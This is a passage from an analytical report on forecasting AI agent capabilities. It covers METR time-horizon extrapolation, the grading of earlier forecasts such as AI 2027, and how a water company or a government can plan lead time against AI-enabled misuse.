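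Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against model release date, which implies a constant doubling time. They estimated it at 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by bootstrap, resampling task families, individual tasks and attempts. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. They trust the slope more than any one model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise all models' horizons together but barely change the slope.

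Extrapolation then takes one formula:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

If the 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 and the target is 8 hours, a full working day, the horizon must grow by a factor of 480/186, or 2.58, which is 1.37 doublings.

| Doubling time | Source | Time from 3 h 6 min to 8 h |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's newer task suite, models since 2024 | 4.0 months |
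| 109 days | METR's older task suite, models since 2024 | 4.9 months |
| 4 months | round figure for the recent trend | 5.5 months |
| 7 months | round figure for 2019 to 2025 | 9.6 months |

So the target date lies between September 2026 and early 2027. The calculation uses the growth rate of 50% horizons to project an 80% horizon. The original data support this, because the two kinds of horizon had nearly equal doubling times.

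The two shortest doubling times differ only because METR changed its tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a new suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper, which shortened the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of only about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, but they think this is too short because annotators underestimated the lengths of its easiest tasks.

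The choice of doubling time matters far more in longer extrapolations. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 50% horizon to one month of work, or 167 hours, and got an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If they used only models from 2024 and 2025, the date could be as early as the beginning of 2027. They warn that neither estimate includes future changes in the trend or the difference between test tasks and real work, which account for most of their uncertainty.

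Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also imprecise. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software, and agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. A company that compares agents with its own experienced staff has to shorten the horizon by two to four doublings, which moves the forecast date back 9 to 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

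Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the human sample was small and biased and that the tasks are too artificial to support any conclusion about the automation of work. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Kwa and colleagues had already examined part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". They found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved on them at a similar pace. This gives some support to the slope, though even the messiest of those tasks were scored automatically.

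There is now some evidence from outside the test suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI released about its own research work. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents completed at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but they concern the slope, which Kwa and colleagues considered the safer part of their result.

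Which trend to use depends on the work. An attacker finds out at once whether he has got into a network, so his task resembles METR's in the most important respect, and slow progress on research should not reassure the water company much. An education ministry thinking about office jobs, where people may disagree about whether a task went well, has more reason to use the slower trend.

### A measure near its ceiling

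METR can measure a time horizon only with tasks that agents sometimes fail. If an agent completes nearly everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any task in the set. The data then cover only the part of the curve where the success rate is high, so many curves fit about equally well. Success or failure on a few long tasks can move the estimate by hours.

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At a four-month doubling time, the error in this single measurement spans 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

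Technical choices also affect estimates more near the ceiling. METR (2026) reported in March correcting a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress, which is small compared with Opus 4.6's interval. But the correction also changed the slope, because it mainly affected the newest models. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in May 2026.

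METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, presents new tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, but their lengths are estimates. If the estimates are double the true lengths, time horizons in that range will be one doubling too long.

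The update also included tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the trend line for checkable tasks will learn little about when agents can do work that requires judgement.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. This is third-hand, and Faisal gives no success rate. If the figure is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the 80% horizon could be from under 4 hours to 10 hours, depending on whether the gap between the two horizons is as wide as Opus 4.5's or as narrow as in the early models. Even with a new measurement, it is uncertain whether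 agents' 80% horizon has passed eight hours.

### What expert panels and structural models add

A panel of forecasters can consider factors that a curve leaves out, such as a chip shortage, a new law or doubts about the benchmark. The organiser asks each member for a date or a probability and usually reports the median. In a prediction market, participants instead use money or points to trade contracts that pay out if an event happens by a certain date, and observers read the price as a probability.

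The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, has reported a panel median of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, whereas the extrapolation above gives late 2026 or early 2027. Horizons would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 to 8 hours sometime in 2030 if they doubled every 32 to 40 months, at least four times as slowly as the seven-month trend. Some panel members may have expected progress to slow sharply, and others may have answered without the latest measurements in mind. A planner can't tell which from the median, and would learn more from the members' reasons or from asking them directly what doubling time they expect.

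Panels can also revise their answers a great deal. The large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, which was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, according to Sarma and colleagues. Wording the same question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so some of the spread will remain however carefully the organisers define their terms.

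Structural models start from the causes of progress. Compute-centric models, for example, project how much companies will spend on chips, how much computing power that will buy, and what models trained with it will be able to do. Some structural models also include a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses such a loop. Witkin quotes the group as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

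A simple version shows what the loop does. Let the first doubling of the horizon take 4 months and each later one 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

Going from 8 hours to 167 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, which would take 17.5 months with a constant doubling time and just under 15 months with the loop. Twenty doublings would take 80 months and 35 months respectively. With the loop, any number of doublings fits within 40 months, so the forecast horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. Kwa and colleagues accept that an AI with general human-level ability could technically have an infinite horizon, but the forecast date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and there is little data to estimate that percentage. For a target one or two doublings away, the water company can ignore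 the loop.

METR recently measured how strong the loop is at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

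If a trend fitted to the earlier period puts a capability 12 months away, the capability would be about 6 months away at 1.9 times that pace, and between 4 and 8 months away across the interval. But the estimated speedup applies to one company, and outsiders cannot check it well. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would exaggerate the acceleration.

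The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A structural model with a feedback loop can incorporate such a finding, but somebody still has to choose the strength of the loop. Sarma and colleagues also complain that the most influential models have not been independently validated.

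### What no fitted interval contains

A bootstrap resamples the existing models, so it cannot produce a trend that none of them followed. Almost all the models in Pimpale and colleagues' data got their gains from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering and which could give better answers with more computing time. Apart from o1 itself, hardly anything in the data reflects this change. The forecasters therefore warn that their estimates might be too conservative, though Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), attributes this view to only some of them. Even so, the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 was below the high-elicitation forecast.

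Trends can break quickly even when the data are recent. The *Think Fast* project measured time horizons for models answering without first writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the same measure at probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Even the low end of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several dependent steps of reasoning, which is consistent with a change in design or training but does not prove one.

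A change in training can also slow progress. Suppose some of the recent speed came from moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget, there is little left to move, so further gains have to come from bigger budgets or better methods. Kwa and colleagues expect that training models to act as agents, and later automating research, would probably shorten the doubling time. They also expect that limits on the growth of computing power could lengthen it.

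A forecaster can calculate how far such a change would move the date, but not how likely the change is. In the eight-hour example, a doubling time of two months would shorten the wait from 5.5 months to 2.7, and a doubling time of fourteen months would lengthen it to 19. The odds of either change have to come from judgement, and a planner should ask for them separately from the fitted interval.

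## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Some forecasts about AI agents are now old enough to check. Those that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025 are the easiest to check because they gave exact benchmark scores for January 2026 and dates with ranges. Others came from a survey, an expert panel, a scenario and an AI company. These forecasts overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

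### The February 2025 forecasts

By the end of 2025, agents had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 82% on Cybench and 1.13 on RE-Bench, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A fair check compares the low-elicitation forecasts with results from simple scaffolds, and the high-elicitation forecasts with results from the best systems.

For Cybench, the same result has to be compared with both forecasts, the one for agents with a simple scaffold and the one for the best systems. Anthropic measured the 82% with Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of the 40 tasks, counting single attempts. It gave the model a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools, a setup close to the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used. A more elaborate scaffold might have scored higher, so 82% is a lower bound for the best systems.

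| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome | Error in points | Approximate error in months | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | low | 54% | no comparable result | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 87% | 80.9% | 6 | 3 | too optimistic |
| Cybench | low | 55% | 82% | 27 | 11 | too conservative |
| Cybench | high | 66% | at least 82% | at least 16 | at least 6 | too conservative |
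| RE-Bench | low | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 | 17 | too conservative |

Each error in months is the gap between the forecast and the actual score in log-odds, divided by the forecast's monthly rise in log-odds. For SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, the forecast rises from 87% in January 2026 to 90% in March, or about 0.148 in log-odds a month. The actual score was 0.457 below the forecast, a lag of about three months. That slope is based on only two months, so the true lag could be four or five months. The RE-Bench figure is even rougher, because the outcome comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and the scaffold may not match METR's.

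The forecasts of dates can be scored too:

| Benchmark and threshold | Elicitation | Forecast date | 95% interval | First reported | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | low | January 2028 | – | no comparable result | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | high | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | not by February 2026 | not settled |
| Cybench, 90% | low | June 2027 | – | probably February 2026 | – |
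| Cybench, 90% | high | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | probably February 2026 | no, too early |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | low | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | by December 2025 | yes |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was still 80.9% in February 2026, so no agent had reached 90% before the forecast interval began. The forecast will be wrong only if no agent reaches 90% by September 2027.

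The date when agents reached 90% on Cybench is less certain because sources describe Claude Opus 4.6's results differently. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its later model Claude Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 a perfect score in single attempts, but on a subset of 35 tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 89% on that subset and 82% on the fuller set, so the five omitted tasks were probably harder than average. If Opus 4.6 had failed all five, it would have scored 87.5% on the whole benchmark, and solving just one would have brought it to 90%. AI World, however, describes Opus 4.6's score as about 100% within 30 attempts and credits Mythos Preview with the first perfect score in single attempts. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so even if it was the first model to reach 90%, agents reached that score by the first month of the three-year forecast interval.

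One miss does not show that the method is unsound. Even if three 95% intervals were accurate and independent, at least one would miss about 14% of the time. The score on a single day also depends on when companies release models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 60% on Cybench, between the two forecasts for January. Judged on that model, the forecasts would have looked excellent, but they looked poor about two months later, after the release of Opus 4.5.

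### Why the errors went in different directions

Pimpale and colleagues worried that their forecasts might be too conservative, and they were right about Cybench and RE-Bench. They had noticed that elaborate scaffolds improved Cybench scores much less than SWE-bench scores, and suspected that few people had tried hard to get good results on Cybench. Their "high-elicitation" data for Cybench therefore reflected fairly weak elicitation. A planner who sees little difference between the low- and high-elicitation forecasts should ask how hard anyone has tried to raise the score.

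Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the forecast. One possible explanation is that faulty problems held them near 80%. Epoch AI doubted this, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10% and, in its own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of about 84%, which makes the explanation more plausible. Models could also have remembered the solutions to some of the 87%, which would weaken Epoch AI's evidence.

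Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 also suggest that the forecast was more accurate about the models than about the benchmark. On 45 of the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, the new model solved 21 on average, about as many as Opus 4.5. But it did better than Opus 4.5 on every task in one of Anthropic's own suites of machine-learning tests. If the models had stopped improving, both kinds of score should have levelled off. This evidence isn't proof, since skills can grow at different rates.

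### Survey respondents and expert panels

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict end-of-year benchmark scores. Their median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench, close to the fitted curve's 87% and 66% and wrong in the same directions. On RE-Bench they were much more accurate than the curve, with a median forecast of 1.1 against an actual score of 1.13. The curve was fitted to only eight models, while some respondents reasoned that the new reasoning models would be good at tasks with quick feedback.

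The respondents also did well on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems (40% forecast, 40.7% reached), but were too conservative about OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% reached). Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave for their forecasts to find out what went wrong on Cybench. Some had treated the benchmark as hard without extrapolating its trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Planners mostly need forecasts of what agents can do, which is different from what companies will report.

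Several respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores that its creators thought possible. Others extrapolated from an old SWE-bench score of 55%, although OpenAI's o3 had since reached 71.7%. A planner can catch both mistakes by checking the maximum possible score and the age of the starting figure for any forecast.

Expert panels have recently been too conservative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The horizon was already 3.1 hours in May, and if it doubles every four months, it would reach the forecast about 16 days later. The institute's panel also expected a score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, although a model had reached 33%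 on an earlier problem set. The sets may differ in difficulty, so the size of that error is uncertain.

### A scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress until it automates its own development. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real progress with that in the scenario. A score of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

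They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. One of the largest misses was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends a good deal on the averaging method. The authors averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative. The grade for time horizons depends even more on the choice of baseline. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a trajectory from the underlying model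 without the error.

The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17%. According to the blog Second Thoughts, this is mostly because the graders, who also wrote the scenario, had lowered their estimate of the starting level. They wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. They now think the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had believed it to be at the start of the year. AI Futures Project concedes that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. The wrong starting level still matters to a planner because it delays every later date.

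In August 2026, AI Futures Project regraded the scenario at 70 to 90% of its predicted pace, with a central figure of about 75%. Progress may have sped up, but AI Futures Project had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and some of the predictions about computing power. The difference between the two grades is therefore not a reliable measure of acceleration. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places 24 months away takes 37 months, and at 75% it takes 32.

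The scenario was less accurate on politics and public opinion. In it, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026. The authors haven't heard of this happening and think they would have if it had. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting how many people would see AI as a major public issue.

### Dates for very powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described these as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has added that they would carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by themselves. Neither description includes a precise test that would prove the prediction wrong.

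Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplies a test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, infers that such systems could do practically all AI research without human help, along with most office work that people can do remotely. If AI clearly cannot do any of this by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Redwood Research put the chance of success at about 6%. It also worked backwards to the milestones that Anthropic's date would require:

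| Date | Speedup of Anthropic's research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day of human work |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | – | practically all research engineering |

Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that the speedup was on schedule. In February 2026 the median respondent reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6, and in April the average reported speedup in coding was fourfold. But these are self-reports from users of the company's own product. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects rapid progress, estimated that the true coding speedup was about twofold.

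The length of tasks that agents can complete fell far behind the timeline. Redwood Research suggests halving METR's 50% horizons to estimate what agents can do inside a company. If the third-hand report of a one-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra is right, halving it gives about 20 working hours in the autumn of 2026, when the timeline required many months. Missing these milestones doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, because Redwood Research reconstructed them and Anthropic never committed to them. Redwood Research believes that an earlier prediction by Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, failed.

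However, Redwood Research was too conservative about the near term. It extrapolated METR's trend to an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but agents had passed that by May. A forecaster can be right to doubt a distant milestone and still underestimate progress over the next six months.

If Anthropic's prediction fails, a planner should not conclude too much from the failure. Suppose Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, as Redwood Research assumes, while Redwood Research's own estimate was 6%. Failure would then be less than twice as likely under Redwood Research's forecast as under Anthropic's, whereas success would be about eight times as likely under Anthropic's.

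Over several years, forecasts on the website Metaculus for the arrival of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. During 2025 and 2026 the forecast dates moved later. These questions have not resolved, so we can't yet tell whether the earlier forecasts were wrong or the current ones are. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier by August 2026, so a planner who changed plans with every revision would have reversed direction within a year.

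### How far to widen a range

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time and their 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time. Few public records are detailed enough to test this. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is a useful warning about confident year-ahead predictions, but we can't tell whether the writers were overconfident because they didn't state probabilities.

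Earlier forecasts give a rough idea of how large timing errors can be. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% on Cybench in 22 months, but agents took about 12. They also expected agents to take 22 months to reach human expert level on RE-Bench, which took at most 10. Events in *AI 2027*, however, have been taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as predicted.

As a rule of thumb, a planner can halve and double the expected wait. If a forecast puts a capability 24 months away, the planner should consider what happens if it arrives in 12 months or in 48. For Cybench, halving the wait would have given a start date of January 2026, early enough to include the actual result, while the published interval began too late, in April. For RE-Bench, halving would have given a start date slightly too late, but the published interval began early enough. It is therefore safer to use the earlier of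 the two start dates and the later of the two end dates. This rule is based on a handful of cases, all with waits of about two years or less, and a planner should replace it as more forecasts come due.

Forecasters make similar adjustments themselves. In 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a model that gave December 2028 as the date for an AI that surpasses the best human programmers. He moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unidentified mistakes in the model, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. A colleague recently adjusted a model's estimates for automated coding, lowering the chance by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second change roughly doubles the chance that the milestone comes after 2034.

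Widening a date range does not help if the forecast is wrong about who will have the capability. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which expected general AI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the rest as undecided. The wrong one was that open models would fade. The water company's likely attackers depend on open models, so the company could have correctly predicted when the most advanced models would gain a capability and still misjudged its own danger.

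### Why forecasters miss together

The fitted curve, the survey and *AI 2027* were all too high on SWE-bench Verified, and the curve and the survey were both too low on Cybench. A planner who took the agreement between these forecasts as confirmation would have become more confident in forecasts that were wrong.

Averaging many forecasts removes only the errors that forecasters do not share. If each of n forecasters has a typical error of s, and any two errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is

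s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging the forecasts of 421 people reduces the error to about 5% of a single forecaster's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 71% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, recruiting another thousand people would hardly reduce the error further.

Forecasters share errors partly because they all use the same few benchmark scores and METR's measurements. If a benchmark has a hidden ceiling, or a new training method appears, everyone who extrapolates from it errs in the same direction. Forecasters also talk to each other. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and that few groups build independent models. AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters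 saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

Redwood Research based its milestones for Anthropic on the timeline of *AI 2027*, compressed to 60% of its length, so agreement between the two forecasts deserves caution. So does agreement between one group's own estimates. The AI Futures Project recently estimated the date of automated coding from time horizons, from the speedup of programmers and from company revenue, and was encouraged that the three dates were close. But the same people chose the inputs for all three estimates, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

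A planner gains more from adding a forecaster who uses different evidence than from adding one who reads the same chart. For the water company, that evidence could be an insurer's claims records or an incident-response firm's account of what attackers are doing.

### From one year of benchmarks to ten years of social effects

AI Digest's respondents did noticeably worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

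The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that the forecasters underestimated how much models can help non-experts. The laboratory trial of novices makes that conclusion less clear, and OpenAI may have raised the rating only as a precaution.

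High test scores don't always mean that a model is useful in practice, even inside an AI company. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic then asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. Five at first said that this was likely or already possible. When Anthropic asked those five to clarify, some had been thinking of an easier threshold and the others had become more pessimistic, so none still held that view. Staff found that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks by itself and to understand the organisation's priorities.

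The METR trial that the AI Futures Project had not foreseen is a similar reason to be cautious about self-reports. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Sarma and colleagues also cite Danish labour data that show minimal economic effects through early 2024, and note that electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. Forecasters therefore need to predict separately how long social effects will lag behind benchmark scores, though this evidence doesn't prove that AI will spread slowly.

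Small errors also compound over ten years. If a forecaster overestimates an annual growth factor by 20%, the forecast will be 20% too high after one year and more than six times the correct value after ten. An accurate forecast for the first year doesn't show that the forecaster has the right growth rate. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later, with no statistically significant difference.

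Long-range forecasts of general AI have almost no record to check. Sarma and colleagues stress that general AI has not arrived, so no forecast of its arrival date has come true, and that good calibration on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. They cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

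Some long-range forecasts may never prove clearly right or wrong. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slow it down, capabilities that arrive later than forecast will not show that the forecast was wrong. A forecast can also lead people to prevent the harm it describes. If the water company separates its pumping controls because of a forecast and no attack succeeds, that is no evidence that the forecast overestimated agents' abilities.

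## Working out how much lead time a forecast gives

With one calculation, the water company can turn a forecast date for frontier agents into the latest date on which it can start work:

latest start = forecast frontier date + delay until the relevant people have the capability − preparation time

The first two terms add up to the date by which the protection must work. The lead time is the period between a usable warning and that date. If the lead time is longer than the preparation time, the company can use the difference to wait for better evidence. If it is shorter, the company will be unprotected for a while even if it starts preparing immediately.

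The delay also determines what kind of evidence the company can wait for. If gangs get the capability six months after the frontier, a company that needs three months to prepare can wait until somebody demonstrates the capability and still finish in time. A company that needs 18 months would finish a year too late if it waited, so it has to act on a forecast.

### Three stages, and what has to be ready before each

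Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages in the arrival of an AI capability. In the first, the capability exists, probably only inside the company that developed it. The second is operational deployment, when it is part of widely used products or workflows. In the third, it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

Some measures have to be ready before the capability they address exists. For Sarma and colleagues, a model becomes a concern as soon as it can help design dangerous pathogens, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. Governments therefore need skilled evaluators and access to unreleased models before then, and the developer needs to have already secured the model's parameters against theft.

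The water company has more time than the developer because the company's danger begins when gangs can use the capability. That can happen before or after operational deployment. A gang can download an open-weight model before any popular product includes it, and a popular product may have safeguards that keep gangs from misusing it.

Help for displaced workers belongs to the last stage. Governments can wait for actual job losses before they spend money on it, but Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislative and administrative work to set up. The laws and offices therefore have to exist before the losses begin. If AI took over a large share of office work quickly, even these programmes might not be enough, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

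People who disagree about whether to adopt a policy may really disagree about when AI will reach a given capability. In war games that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined general AI and how much lead time they thought they had.

A forecast of public benchmark scores usually gives the date a developer will release a model or report its results. By then, the developer will have had the capability internally for some time, so a developer planning its own security needs the earlier date. The water company can use the release date, because researchers usually measure how long open-weight models lag by comparing release dates.

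### The adaptation buffer

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes rules aimed at whichever models are the most advanced (frontier targets) from rules aimed at a set level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid (fixed-capability targets). Reaching the frontier costs more over time because each new leading model takes more computing power and other inputs than the last, while reproducing a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

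She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the few large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A rule against a fixed AI capability has the same problem, and misuse by terrorists or criminals depends on fixed capabilities.

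A rough calculation shows how long falling costs alone would protect the water company. Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies that the cost of a given performance fell tenfold in two years. If that rate held, the delay until a group could afford to train its own model would be

delay = 2 years × log₁₀(training cost now / group's budget)

A gang with $1 million to spend would have to wait four years before it could train a model that costs $100 million to train today. But it can instead download a model that a much richer company has trained and given away, so in practice its wait depends mainly on when such companies release their models.

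Toner's adaptation buffer begins when forecasters can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. For cyber attacks, she suggests using this time to train the operators of essential services, build defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. She offers these suggestions as a sketch and says she is not an expert in the field.

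Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new frontier models private, so that open equivalents follow months or years later. Forecasters and evaluators can lengthen it by recognising a dangerous capability sooner, for instance through trials of how much a model helps novices. Either method can add the same amount of time, but earlier warning is a less dependable way to gain it because a forecast helps only people who believe it and act on it, while a later open release also helps those who ignored the warnings.

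Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The later laboratory trial found no clear effect on how many novices completed the work, but she could still be right about when to start, because a buffer is most useful if it begins before the capability arrives.

She doubts that adaptation will always be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and political conflict, she does not "particularly like our chances". Even with one threat at a time, the buffer may be too short, or operators may find it extremely hard to change their security practices. Somebody could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case the buffer for that capability would be over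 before anyone knew it had started.

### The argument for restricting access

Toner was replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want states to keep AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and small pariah states, much as states already control uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Their plan has three parts:

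- Governments would license sales of advanced chips and inspect data centres. Chips could also check their own location and shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorised country.
- AI companies would protect model parameters against terrorists and disloyal employees, and states would agree not to allow open release of models as capable as expert virologists.
- Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of customers who need access to sensitive capabilities.

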